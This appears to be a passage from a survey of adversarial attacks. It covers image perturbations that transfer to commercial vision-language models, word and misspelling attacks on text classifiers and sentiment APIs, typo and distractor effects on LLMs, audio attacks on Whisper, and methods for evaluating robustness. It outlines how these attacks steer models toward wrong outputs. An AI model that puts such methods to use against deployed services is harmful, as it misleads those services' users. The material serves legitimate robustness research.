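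The paper also proves that, for one gradient step, optimal transport can bring the hidden model closer to the target than matching all clusters equally. The proof assumes that correct matches help the hidden model and wrong ones hurt it, by a clear enough margin. Jia and colleagues say they haven't shown that this assumption holds for any commercial model, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

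The main test used 1,000 pairs per model and an l∞ budget of 16/255. The targeted attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six commercial models. In August 2026 the researchers repeated the test with the same pairs on five newer models, where the success rate averaged 66.7%. The table shows results for seven of the eleven models, alongside those of the two strongest earlier attacks, M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack. M-Attack-v2 comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, whose visibility tests appear in the first section. MPCAttack combines features from several kinds of image model.

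| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks somewhat better than older models from the same companies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. IAU-FOA improved most over earlier attacks on the GPT models, and it nearly doubled their success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol.

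On the first six commercial models, the earlier attacks COA and AnyAttack had average success rates of only 0.1% and 0.6%. The other five earlier attacks averaged between 15.9% and 58.9%, so IAU-FOA improved on methods that already worked fairly often.

FRA-Attack, published earlier in 2026, used only three substitutes, all versions of CLIP. It too compares local details, but it focuses on how the encoder's output varies from one part of the picture to the next. It also smooths the gradient before each step, on the theory that fine-grained patterns in the gradient are mostly specific to the substitute. Smoothing raised the success rate from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash.

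The number of substitutes mattered much more. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the three CLIP encoders with one, FRA-Attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. In Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, using more substitutes made little difference to transfer. Their networks had the same architecture and training data, so any one was probably a good substitute for the others. An ensemble is more useful when the attacker doesn't know what the hidden model is like.

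IAU-FOA's lead over FRA-Attack may therefore come partly from its two extra substitutes. IAU-FOA succeeded 67.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 44.5% for FRA-Attack, but the two were nearly equal on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 74.4% and 72.9%. No experiment has run both attacks with the same substitutes.

The two groups' measurements of M-Attack-v2 agree closely, at 38.3% and 37.9% on GPT-5.4 and 63.0% and 62.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their results differ for AdvDiffVLM, which creates altered images with an image generator. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jia and colleagues report 27.7% and Yuan and colleagues report 1.0%. The most likely reason is that the first group let AdvDiffVLM exceed the budget of 16/255, while the second applied the budget to every attack.

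Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to improve transfer in two ways in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. They begin with a coarse version of the target picture and add detail in stages, so that the search settles the overall subject before the fine texture. They also compare the pictures at intermediate layers of the encoders, choosing layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the final summary. They report that their attack transfers better to both open and commercial models than seven earlier attacks.

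### What counts as success

Because these models answer in sentences instead of giving a label that is either right or wrong, both groups measure an attack's success by comparing descriptions. The attacked model describes the altered picture and, separately, the target picture. GPT-4o, a language model, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the score is at least 0.5 in the IAU-FOA tests, or above 0.5 in the FRA-Attack tests.

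That threshold is lenient. The instructions to GPT-4o assign scores from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details". If the target shows a red fire hydrant on a snowy pavement, a description of the altered panda picture as "a hydrant next to a parked car" could pass. The instructions also allow a high score when one description contains extra information that does not contradict the other, so a description that mentions both a hydrant and a panda might pass. An attack may therefore count as a success even when the model still identifies the picture's original subject.

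Yuan and colleagues report FRA-Attack's success rates at four thresholds, which shows how much the rates depend on the threshold chosen. The last row is a simple average over all six commercial models they tested without extended reasoning.

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
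| Average of six | 85.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% | 6.8% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the attack succeeds only 3.3% to 12.1% of the time. This threshold is probably too strict for most purposes, since it requires descriptions that are nearly identical in meaning. An attacker who wants a panda mistaken for a hydrant doesn't need the model to mention the snow. A threshold of 0.7, where the instructions require the same subject and core meaning, seems closer to what people would call a successful targeted attack. At that threshold, FRA-Attack still succeeds about two times in five.

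Jia and colleagues give success rates only at 0.5. If IAU-FOA's average of 75.0% fell in the same proportion as FRA-Attack's, it would be about 53% at 0.7 and 8% at 0.9. These are rough guesses, because IAU-FOA compares local details differently and its tests limited each description to 25 words.

Counting matching words gives a partial check on the judge. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o name the main subjects of each target picture in up to three nouns, then counted how many of those nouns, or their synonyms, appeared in the description of the altered picture. For GPT-5.4, 73% of the descriptions contained at least one of the nouns, 52% a majority and 20% all of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92%, 76% and 28%. Requiring a majority gives results close to those of the 0.5 threshold. A single matching word is weak evidence, since two unrelated photographs may both show a person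 or a car.

The judge could also find a match where the attack had no effect, for instance if a model gave equally vague descriptions of both pictures. This seems rare for the commercial models, because accidental matches would count as successes and COA's success rate was only 0.1%. It may be common for Gemma-3-27B, an open model. Four older attacks that succeeded at most 2% of the time on every other model scored between 9% and 16% on Gemma. Even at a threshold of 0.9, one of them reached 10%, about the same as FRA-Attack's 9.5%. Running the test on unaltered source photographs would show how many matches occur by chance.

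### The effect of the budget

The budget of 16/255 is twice the one that researchers usually use for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual one for ImageNet. FRA-Attack depends heavily on this allowance. With 100 pairs of photographs, its average success rate on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was:

| l∞ budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
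| 32/255 | 80.0% |

The attack almost never worked at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. This doesn't show that the commercial models are robust at that budget, because the attack aimed for a particular wrong description, which is harder than causing any error, and never queried the hidden model to improve its perturbation. Someone with access to the parameters would probably do much better. The results also can't be compared with robust accuracy on ImageNet, where any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

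A larger budget may still be realistic, because nobody compares the images customers send with an original, and a slightly grainy photograph doesn't look suspicious. Alterations of this size could be good enough for an attacker who sends images as a customer, since people looking for them in the visibility test from the first section missed more than half.

### Cleaning the picture first

Many services already compress or resize the images they receive, and some might add a filter to remove perturbations. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning an image before sending it to the six commercial models. Total-variation minimisation removes small fluctuations and is designed to keep edges. ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks that rebuild the image without the perturbation.

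| Cleaning method | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| Reduction to 4-bit colour | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 38.2% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 38.2% |

These tests used 100 pairs per model, and their starting rate was 85.5%, compared with 75.0% in the main test. The smaller set seems to have been easier to attack. MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 also did about ten points better on it, so there is no sign that the set was especially easy for IAU-FOA.

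JPEG compression, the treatment an image is most likely to undergo in practice, lowered the attack success rate by only about five percentage points. DISCO lowered it by almost 27, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. A median filter, which replaces each colour value with the middle value of its immediate neighbourhood, did nearly as well as DISCO and requires no training.

FRA-Attack was much more sensitive to blur. A light Gaussian blur reduced its success rate on 100 pairs from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4, from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash. JPEG compression had little effect, and cropping the edges and enlarging the rest didn't reduce success on any of the three models. Jia and colleagues did not test Gaussian blur, so IAU-FOA might share this weakness.

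Neither attack was adaptive. An attacker who expected a filter could include it in the optimisation, as IAU-FOA does with changes of brightness and colour, and the perturbation might then survive it. Neither paper measured how much the cleaning harmed descriptions of unaltered photographs, which a service would need to know before blurring every picture its customers send.

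## Text and speech inputs

Attacks on images change many pixel values slightly, whereas an attacker working with text must either replace a word or leave it alone. A text model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and someone with white-box access can compute a gradient for those numbers. But an API accepts only text, and a shifted embedding rarely matches a real word, so the attacker has to use the nearest word, which may not have the intended effect. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, tested this approach with the fast gradient sign method on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It succeeded on 31.5% of long reviews, compared with 86.7% for their own method, which chooses directly among possible edits.

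Readers can see every edit, even of a single letter, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic attack that changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's answer changed from positive to negative, but a person might also read the edited version as negative.

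### Edit distance and meaning

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits, or as one in a common variant. Like the pixel norms, edit distance is easy to compute but a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "the plot is now believable" to "the plot is not believable" reverses the meaning with one edit, whereas replacing "movie" with "film" takes five edits and keeps the meaning the same.

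Many attacks therefore use meaning-preserving substitutions, which replace a word with another that leaves the sense of the text unchanged. To automate the check, an attack can require

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where x′ is the altered text and Sim is usually the cosine between two lists of numbers that a separate model computes for the two texts. The threshold τ sets a minimum similarity, whereas ε sets a maximum change.

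Only people can confirm that an altered text still has the same correct label. The usual check is to show people altered and unaltered texts in random order, ask them to label each one, and compare the error rates. Morris and colleagues recommend also asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserve meaning, and requiring an average of at least 4. They argue that asking whether two texts are "similar" is too lenient, since people may say yes whenever only a few words differ.

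An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label when the task is to distinguish modern from early modern English.

### Ranking words and replacing them

With score access, an attacker can measure how much a word matters by deleting it. TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) present in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gives the word wᵢ the importance

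Iᵢ = F_y(x) − F_y(x without wᵢ),

where F_y is the model's confidence in the original label y. If the deletion changes the answer, the formula also adds the rise in the new class's confidence. A 20-word sentence needs only 21 queries, far fewer than testing an image one value at a time.

TextFooler then works through the words in order of importance, skipping function words such as "the". For each word, it finds likely synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar to the original, and queries the model with the rest. If any synonym changes the model's answer, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

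In one published example, TextFooler changed three words in a movie review and flipped the model's answer from negative to positive. The original review read, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The words below are from that example, but the confidence scores are illustrative.

| Text sent to the model | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|
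| Original | 0.95 |
| "contrived" deleted | 0.60 |
| "totally" deleted | 0.80 |
| "situations" deleted | 0.85 |
| "contrived" replaced with "engineered" | 0.70 |
| "totally" also replaced with "fully" | 0.56 |
| "situations" also replaced with "circumstances" | 0.46 |

The deletions give the three words importance scores of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. After the third replacement, the model labels the text "positive", though a person would still read it as a complaint.

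TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, the leading text classifier of the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review on average. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from choosing which words to change.

### TextBugger and commercial sentiment services

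TextBugger also uses misspellings. Many text models of the period used a fixed dictionary and treated any word outside it as the same "unknown" word. Replacing the l in "terrible" with the digit 1 could therefore hide the word from the model, while a person would still read it easily.

The attack first queries the model with each sentence separately to find those that most strongly support the original label. It then ranks the words in those sentences by how much deleting each one lowers the model's confidence in that label. For each important word, it tries five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike or neighbouring-key character, and substituting a similar word. It keeps the edit that lowers the confidence most.

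Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on ten sentiment services and models. The table shows the results for four large commercial services on long film reviews. The last column gives the attack's success rate after a spelling checker corrected the altered reviews.

| Service | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Success after spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
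| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |

In one case, Amazon's service rated a review 100% negative, then 89% positive after three small misspellings. These results may no longer hold, because the companies told the researchers in 2018 that they would fix the problem and have had years to change their models.

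The spelling checker prevented most of the attack's successes, but the attack was not designed to evade it. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word substitutions, so an attacker who expected it could use more of them. Adversarial texts made on Li's own models also transferred to the commercial services, though on film reviews they succeeded less than 40% of the time.

The alterations mostly left the correct label of each text unchanged. People labelled 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They noticed 30.1% of the added errors and 38.0% of the errors that were already there.

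### Whether substitutions keep the meaning

Whole-word substitutions have done less well when people check them. Jin and colleagues reported that people gave 92% of TextFooler's altered film reviews the same label as the originals, but they tested only 100 sentences with two judges each. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 out of 5, while those of another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in half of TextFooler's texts than in their originals.

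Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the substitutions preserved the meaning, and rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. The attack's success rate against BERT on short reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. A more thorough search under the same restrictions used about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27 and still reached only 12.0%, so a weak search doesn't explain the fall.

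Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people about texts from nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The rate was 85.9% for TextFooler but 55.4%, barely better than guessing, for BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to propose words.

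TextFooler's substitutions often blur the meaning of a review while leaving its overall sentiment recognisable. Most of the errors it causes are therefore real errors if the task is only to label sentiment, but they are much weaker evidence that BERT fails on faithful paraphrases. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate in *BERT is Robust!* that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed fail to preserve meaning. They had people judge individual word substitutions, which is probably a stricter test than asking for a label.

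*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people could write many valid adversarial texts by hand, using substitutions that kept the meaning. BERT's true robustness to rewording therefore lies somewhere between the 11.5% accuracy measured with TextFooler and its clean accuracy.

### Typing errors in current language models

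Current language models split text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A typing error can break a familiar word into rare fragments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of "reason" mistyped as "reaspn".

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, measured the effect of random typing errors on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and phi-4. Their average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, was 71.8%. It fell by 5.1 percentage points when letters were replaced at random, 4.2 when they were replaced with neighbouring keys, 1.9 when adjacent letters were swapped, and 0.6 when letters were doubled. The errors left all numbers intact, so the correct answers stayed the same.

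Accuracy barely changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, and it was 30 to 40 points lower when every word did. Several errors in one word did more harm than similar errors spread across many words, presumably because a reader or a model can infer one damaged letter from the rest. Across all the changes Hu and colleagues tested, accuracy fell more when fewer of the original tokens survived (the correlation between token survival and the change in accuracy was 0.79), while adding new tokens mattered much less.

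These are average losses from random errors, but an attacker could try many versions of a question and keep one that fails. If each version had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, at least one of 20 would cause an error 64% of the time. Real versions are not independent, since some questions are fragile and others aren't, but the loss from the worst of many versions will still be well above the average. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites work by Gan and colleagues in which a small number of adversarial typing errors substantially reduced reasoning performance.

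In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report accuracy losses that fall between the average and the worst case. They applied several kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked each model to reply with only the letter of the answer. For each group of changes, they took the kind that lowered accuracy most on each benchmark, then averaged those losses over the six. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

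| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. Tests like this apply the same kind of change to every question, so an attacker who picked the most harmful change for each question would do more damage.

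Reasoning before answering may make models more robust to altered text. When Hu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, the loss from random letters on 164 GSM8K problems fell from 7.3 points to nothing measurable. Romanou's group saw much less benefit with Claude Opus 4.5, which lost an average of 2.79 points to three harmful word-level changes without reasoning and 2.38 with it. The two tests differ in model, task and the size of the initial loss, so they don't show how far reasoning would protect a current commercial model.

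### Rewording, reordering and irrelevant text

Paraphrasing usually reduces strong models' accuracy only slightly on average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that on paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 56.6% to 55.8% for GPT-4o. Smaller models can lose more. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 points for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on school science questions.

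Paraphrasing can change many answers even when average accuracy falls only slightly. In another test from *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4o answered 79.2% of the original questions correctly. After paraphrasing, it got 6.1% of those wrong but correctly answered 23.3% of the questions it had originally missed. The loss and the gain were each 4.8 points, so accuracy stayed the same even though nearly one answer in ten changed between right and wrong. An attacker who can choose the wording can use only the paraphrases that cause errors.

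The order of the text also matters, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In Hu's experiment, moving the question ahead of the facts lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 2.0 points. The relative loss in accuracy was 3.0% across the three arithmetic sets, but 23.3% among the items that a language model judged to be asking the same question after the reordering. Shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions had no consistent effect.

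Irrelevant sentences do much more harm. They leave the right answer unchanged but can add plausible numbers for the model to misuse. In an example from *Lost in the Noise* (2026), someone adds the possible weights of a cat and a dog to a simple question about the animals. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta was given five worked examples before each arithmetic problem. On problems requiring five reasoning steps, its score for correct steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant sentence to 19% with fifteen.

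*DAGGER* (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems in Bangla, with five worked examples. Adding distracting information to the problems reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, while producing about five times as many tokens. The researchers designed the distractions to mislead, but did not search for the most damaging one for each model.

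Such changes can also affect which model looks best. In *Brittlebench*, a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, most often when it added quotation marks or line breaks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing left the ranking of a larger group mostly unchanged. The results are compatible because *Brittlebench* counts any change in ranking, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores.

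### Perturbing a waveform

Speech is closer to images than to text, because an attacker can change every value in the input slightly by adding a perturbation δ. A recogniser receives a waveform, a list of sound-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. At that rate, ten seconds of speech has 160,000 values, about as many as the photograph in the earlier examples, so the gap between random noise and a chosen perturbation should be roughly as large. A recogniser that works in street noise may therefore still fail on a much quieter sound chosen to cause an error.

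Researchers often state the size of δ as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) defines it as

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ ).

The paper studies models that remove noise from recordings. Its attacks perturb a recording with the aim of changing the speech in the cleaned version. The perturbation has a tenth of the recording's l2 length at 20 decibels and a hundredth at 40. A transcription service that cleans audio first would have to protect the noise-removal model as well as the transcription model.

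The ratio doesn't settle whether people can hear δ. A loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in pitch and time, an effect known as masking. An attacker can exploit it by placing most of the perturbation under the loudest parts of the speech. In outline, the attack minimises

L( f(x + δ), t ) + λ · A(δ),

where t is the transcript the attacker wants, A measures how audible δ is, and λ sets how much audibility counts.

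*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) tested whether such a perturbation could survive being played aloud. The researchers played each altered recording ten times through a portable speaker, recorded it with a laptop and counted only exact matches with the target transcript as successes. A larger λ made the attack quieter and, contrary to their expectations, more effective, but it also needed many more optimisation steps. The attack requires the recogniser's parameters, so an outsider with only API access would have to estimate gradients or rely on transfer.

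### Word error rate and attacks on Whisper

Word error rate, or WER, compares a transcript with what the speaker said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "do not send the payment today" and the recogniser writes "do send a payment to day". It has deleted "not", replaced "the" with "a", replaced "today" with "to" and inserted "day". The WER is (2 + 1 + 1)/6, or 67%. Losing "not" contributes only 17 points of that, although it is the one error that reverses the instruction. A targeted attack can therefore do serious harm at a low WER.

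In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), an attack called Muting Whisper raised the word error rate (WER) of Whisper-small, a version of OpenAI's open speech recogniser, to 99.52% on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. The attack makes the recogniser end the transcript too early, so nearly all the errors are probably missing words. An empty transcript has a WER of exactly 100%, and inserted words can push the figure higher.

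Muting Whisper uses one short sound that works on many recordings. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) says that attacks that distort a transcript usually need a new perturbation for each recording. Muting is therefore more practical against live speech, where an attacker can't know what someone will say.

Adversarial training brought the word error rate under the Muting Whisper attack back close to its level on clean recordings. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also introduces an attack that perturbs a more abstract representation of the speech and then converts it back into sound. Error rates under this second attack stayed high on the defended models, so their resistance to small waveform changes didn't extend to this kind of change.

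Speech transcripts can also cause errors in language models. Hu and colleagues rewrote GSM8K problems as conversational speech, and average accuracy across five models fell by 5.7 points. Removing "um" and similar fillers didn't recover the loss. When another language model condensed the spoken version, as some dictation tools do, accuracy fell by 26.3 points, partly because condensing sometimes changed the question. Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of typing errors on Qwen3-8B, but it raised the model's loss on condensed speech from 27.0 to 33.5 points. The experiment used generated text and no audio, so it doesn't include words that a speech recogniser would mishear.

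## How robustness is measured

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples within the perturbation budget for 300 of those 900. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. The true value can't be higher, since the 300 errors are real, but it could be 40%, or zero.

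Researchers settle for this bound because the exact value is practical to compute only for small models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, which introduces a public ranking of robust models, that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Proofs of robustness give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

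An attacker needs only one attack that works, so testers who run several should combine the results image by image. If two attacks each leave 600 of 1,000 photographs correctly labelled, but only 400 are correctly labelled under both, the robust accuracy is 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this per-image method rather than the average for the best single attack.

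### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a defence makes an attack fail by hiding the gradient but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Suppose a service rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it runs the classifier. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the slope of the loss at 100 is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. But the usual budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise 100 to 108, which rounds to 112, so the adversarial examples may all still exist.

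Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of masking. Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, where the slope is missing or wrong. Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the picture or the network at random, so a gradient measured on one run is of little use for predicting the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, in which the gradient is a product of many slopes. For example, a hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to less than 10⁻³⁰.

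A tester with white-box access can work around each of these. If a cleaning step g returns almost the picture it received, the tester runs the whole defence as usual but computes the gradient as if g had done nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

If the defence applies a random change t, the tester averages over many draws, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

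∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ].

For long computations, the tester either uses the first approximation again or rewrites the problem in variables whose gradient behaves well.

Athalye's group applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. None of the nine had a proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The table shows some of the results, with an l∞ budget of 0.031 for the new attacks.

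| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each picture more typical. The same kind of adversarial training as in the second row kept about 50% accuracy without the encoding, so the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because it weakened the attack used in training. The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed figure.

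The paper also lists five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack success rate.

In the original thermometer encoding paper, a black-box attack using adversarial examples transferred from another model cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. This is a sign that the white-box test overstated the model's robustness.

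A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, especially for networks that inject random noise, even though the list doesn't cover every case of masking.

### Adaptive attacks

The better safeguard is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. Almost no one tested defences this way in 2017, but by 2020 nearly every new defence came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether those tests were good enough. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, lowered the accuracy of every one below its published claim, and found that most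 added no robustness.

Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken a different defence. Others maximised a loss that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose a defence rejects any picture to which a detector gives a suspicion score above 0.5, and the attack maximises the classification loss minus that score. A picture with a huge classification loss and a suspicion score of 0.9 does very well on this measure, but the defence rejects it. Even a perfect search would return a useless picture. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Their own attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced.

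Image-cleaning filters show how much difference it makes when an attack adapts to the defence. Athalye's group tested five of them, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests, but accuracy fell to zero once the attack took the filter into account. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression with software agents that read web pages as images. On 60 web-shop pages, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.

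*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It finds no current defence that is scalable, provable and robust in practice for the systems that companies now deploy.

### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take experts time to design, and two experts may design different ones. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a standard minimum test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. All the settings are fixed, so a researcher can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

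**APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the search. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and exposes models that looked robust only because someone had tuned PGD badly.

**APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that a small calculation shows. Let the scores for "panda", "gibbon" and "indri" be 5, 3 and 1, which gives "panda" a confidence of about 87%. Multiply every score by 100. The label stays the same for every possible picture, so robustness hasn't changed, but the confidence in "gibbon" is now about e⁻²⁰⁰, which a computer working in ordinary 32-bit precision rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy disappears with it. The replacement loss, called the difference of logits ratio, is

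−( right score − best other score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score ).

It equals −2/4 before the multiplication and −200/400 after, so rescaling the scores can't hide anything from it.

FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, rather than the perturbation that maximizes loss within a fixed budget. It also uses gradients, but Croce and Hein report that it works on some models with masked gradients.

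**Square Attack**, the random search described earlier, needs no gradients, so it can find errors that masking hides from the other three.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic defences with AutoAttack and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

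Researchers sometimes shorten the AutoAttack test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, one of the test's attacks, and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. The resulting accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than the full test gives. This error is small, but it can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

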